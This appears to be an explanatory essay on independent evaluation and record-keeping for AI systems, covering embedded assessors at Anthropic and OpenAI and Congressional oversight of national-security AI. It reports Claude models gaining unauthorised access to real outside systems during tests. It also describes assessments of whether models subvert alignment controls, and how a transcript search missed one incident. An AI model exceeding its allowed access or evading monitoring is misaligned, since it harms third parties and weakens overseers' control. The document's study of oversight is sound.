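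Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, published by the French technology site Clubic, that the company cannot veto their findings. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

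The redactions can be extensive. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, though they cannot check METR's reasoning themselves.

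OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors. Two have set out their terms in some detail:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
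| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
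| What they may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refused confirmations affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Of the other two, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than outside review.

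Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem able to talk to employees. She says such conversations "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that the field does not yet have standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

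The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter more to a government than the missing messages. An agency may use a version of a model that the public never sees, and a published assessment of the public version might not apply to it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A large government customer with cleared staff could demand complete findings in its contract too, which would be a good use of the leverage Nguyen describes.

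### Who needs help before acting and who needs records afterwards

An analyst has to judge a label before anyone acts on it. An investigator arrives later, often knows by then that the label was wrong, and wants to find out why. They need different things from both logs and explanations:

| Who | Main question | Useful records | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or officer, before acting | Is this output right? | Source and date of the underlying data; test results for similar cases | One that points to evidence they can check quickly |
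| Investigator or inspector general | What went wrong, and who could have caught it? | The exact input, model version, output and display | A faithful account of what produced the output |
| Court | Did officials act lawfully on what they knew? | What the official saw, checked and decided, with times | The AI's part in the decision, and the official's own reasons |
| Legislature | Does this keep happening, and should the law change? | Counts of errors, overrides and incidents across systems | How the system tends to fail |

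Faithfulness matters far more after an error, because investigators need to know what the software relied on if they are to prevent another. The model's stated reasoning is at best a lead, but investigators have weeks to test it. If the log holds the original image and the agency has kept the same version of the model, they can alter the image and run the software again. That test is impossible if the supplier has replaced the model, so contracts should require suppliers to preserve old versions.

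The Cipher Brief's commentary distinguishes two records that agencies should keep about data. Provenance is where the data came from, and lineage is what happened to them afterward, including who changed or validated them. Both would matter for an outdated target entry like the one reported at Minab.

The log should also record what the officer did and why. If it contains only a click on "approve", an inspector general cannot tell whether the officer opened the source or how long the officer looked. Officers' later recollections are weak evidence, since people misreport their own reasoning and by then know the outcome. A one-line reason written before the strike would be better evidence and would take a few seconds per target.

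Records help people find a model's failures only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff discovered this group only while collecting material to share with METR, an outside reviewer.

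Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. One person reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have needed more than 75 working years, so some automation was unavoidable. Investigators of AI may therefore depend on an AI's output. Here, a Claude model judged what Claude models had done. Investigators can test such a model as they would any other classifier, by planting known incidents in the records and counting how many it finds.

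### Secrecy on top of opacity

In national security, classification often keeps records from the people who need them afterwards. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks treats this secrecy as the second black box, the first being the AI model itself. Better interpretability would open only the first. Even if a Pentagon official learned exactly why software had labelled a truck a launcher, Congress might never hear about the resulting strike.

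Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, praises Deeks for showing how this obstructs each of the usual checks. Government lawyers who must judge whether an operation is legal will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why a weapon failed, how autonomous it was, or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report. They may therefore not know which incidents to investigate.

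Deeks argues in Just Security that secrecy makes sloppiness and groupthink more likely, even among capable and well-meaning officials. At an event described by Carnegie Mellon University, she accepted that the United States will need AI to respond to cyber attacks faster than people can, but warned that a clash between such tools could escalate into open conflict "almost accidentally".

Most of her remedies are for Congress. She proposes a law that would:

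- restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security and ban AI from nuclear command and control;
- require reports to Congress like those for covert action, and prompt notice of certain decisions, as the War Powers Resolution requires for military action;
- create a joint committee on AI.

She also suggests an independent board of experts with security clearances inside the executive branch, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. She calls for "radical transparency" about how the military intends to use AI, which could include how it tests data and trains people to avoid automation bias.

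Patel supports much of this but doubts that agencies would volunteer more than boilerplate, and so looks for ways to compel disclosure. Congress already requires officials to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the redacted versions have taught the public much about how surveillance programmes work. Congress could require similar reviews for AI. Patel also suggests publishing summaries of agencies' inventories of high-impact AI, setting minimum staffing for oversight offices, and having those offices report directly to congressional committees. The president rescinded the 2024 rules behind the inventories in June 2026, so Congress might first have to require the inventories themselves.

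Deeks also considers whether technology companies could act as a check. In 2025, Patel thought this unlikely because the companies were pushing for more AI in national security. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is some evidence against that prediction, but a contract dispute provides little information about how officials use a system day to day.

Publishing test results can help an enemy, and neither remedy removes that risk. If an agency announced that its launcher-detection software was right only 40% of the time in woodland, the enemy would know to hide its launchers there. This is a reason to give detailed results to cleared overseers, such as Deeks's expert board, and to publish only the kinds of test an agency runs and whether the system passed.

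The hardest practical question may be what should trigger a report to Congress. Patel points out that rules for covert action and war powers were written for separate, identifiable events, while software that supports commanders may run all day and produce thousands of outputs. Nobody could usefully report each one. Congress could require notice when a system's measured error rate exceeds a set threshold, or when officials learn that a strike relied on a false output. Both triggers would require agencies to check outputs against the facts and keep the results.
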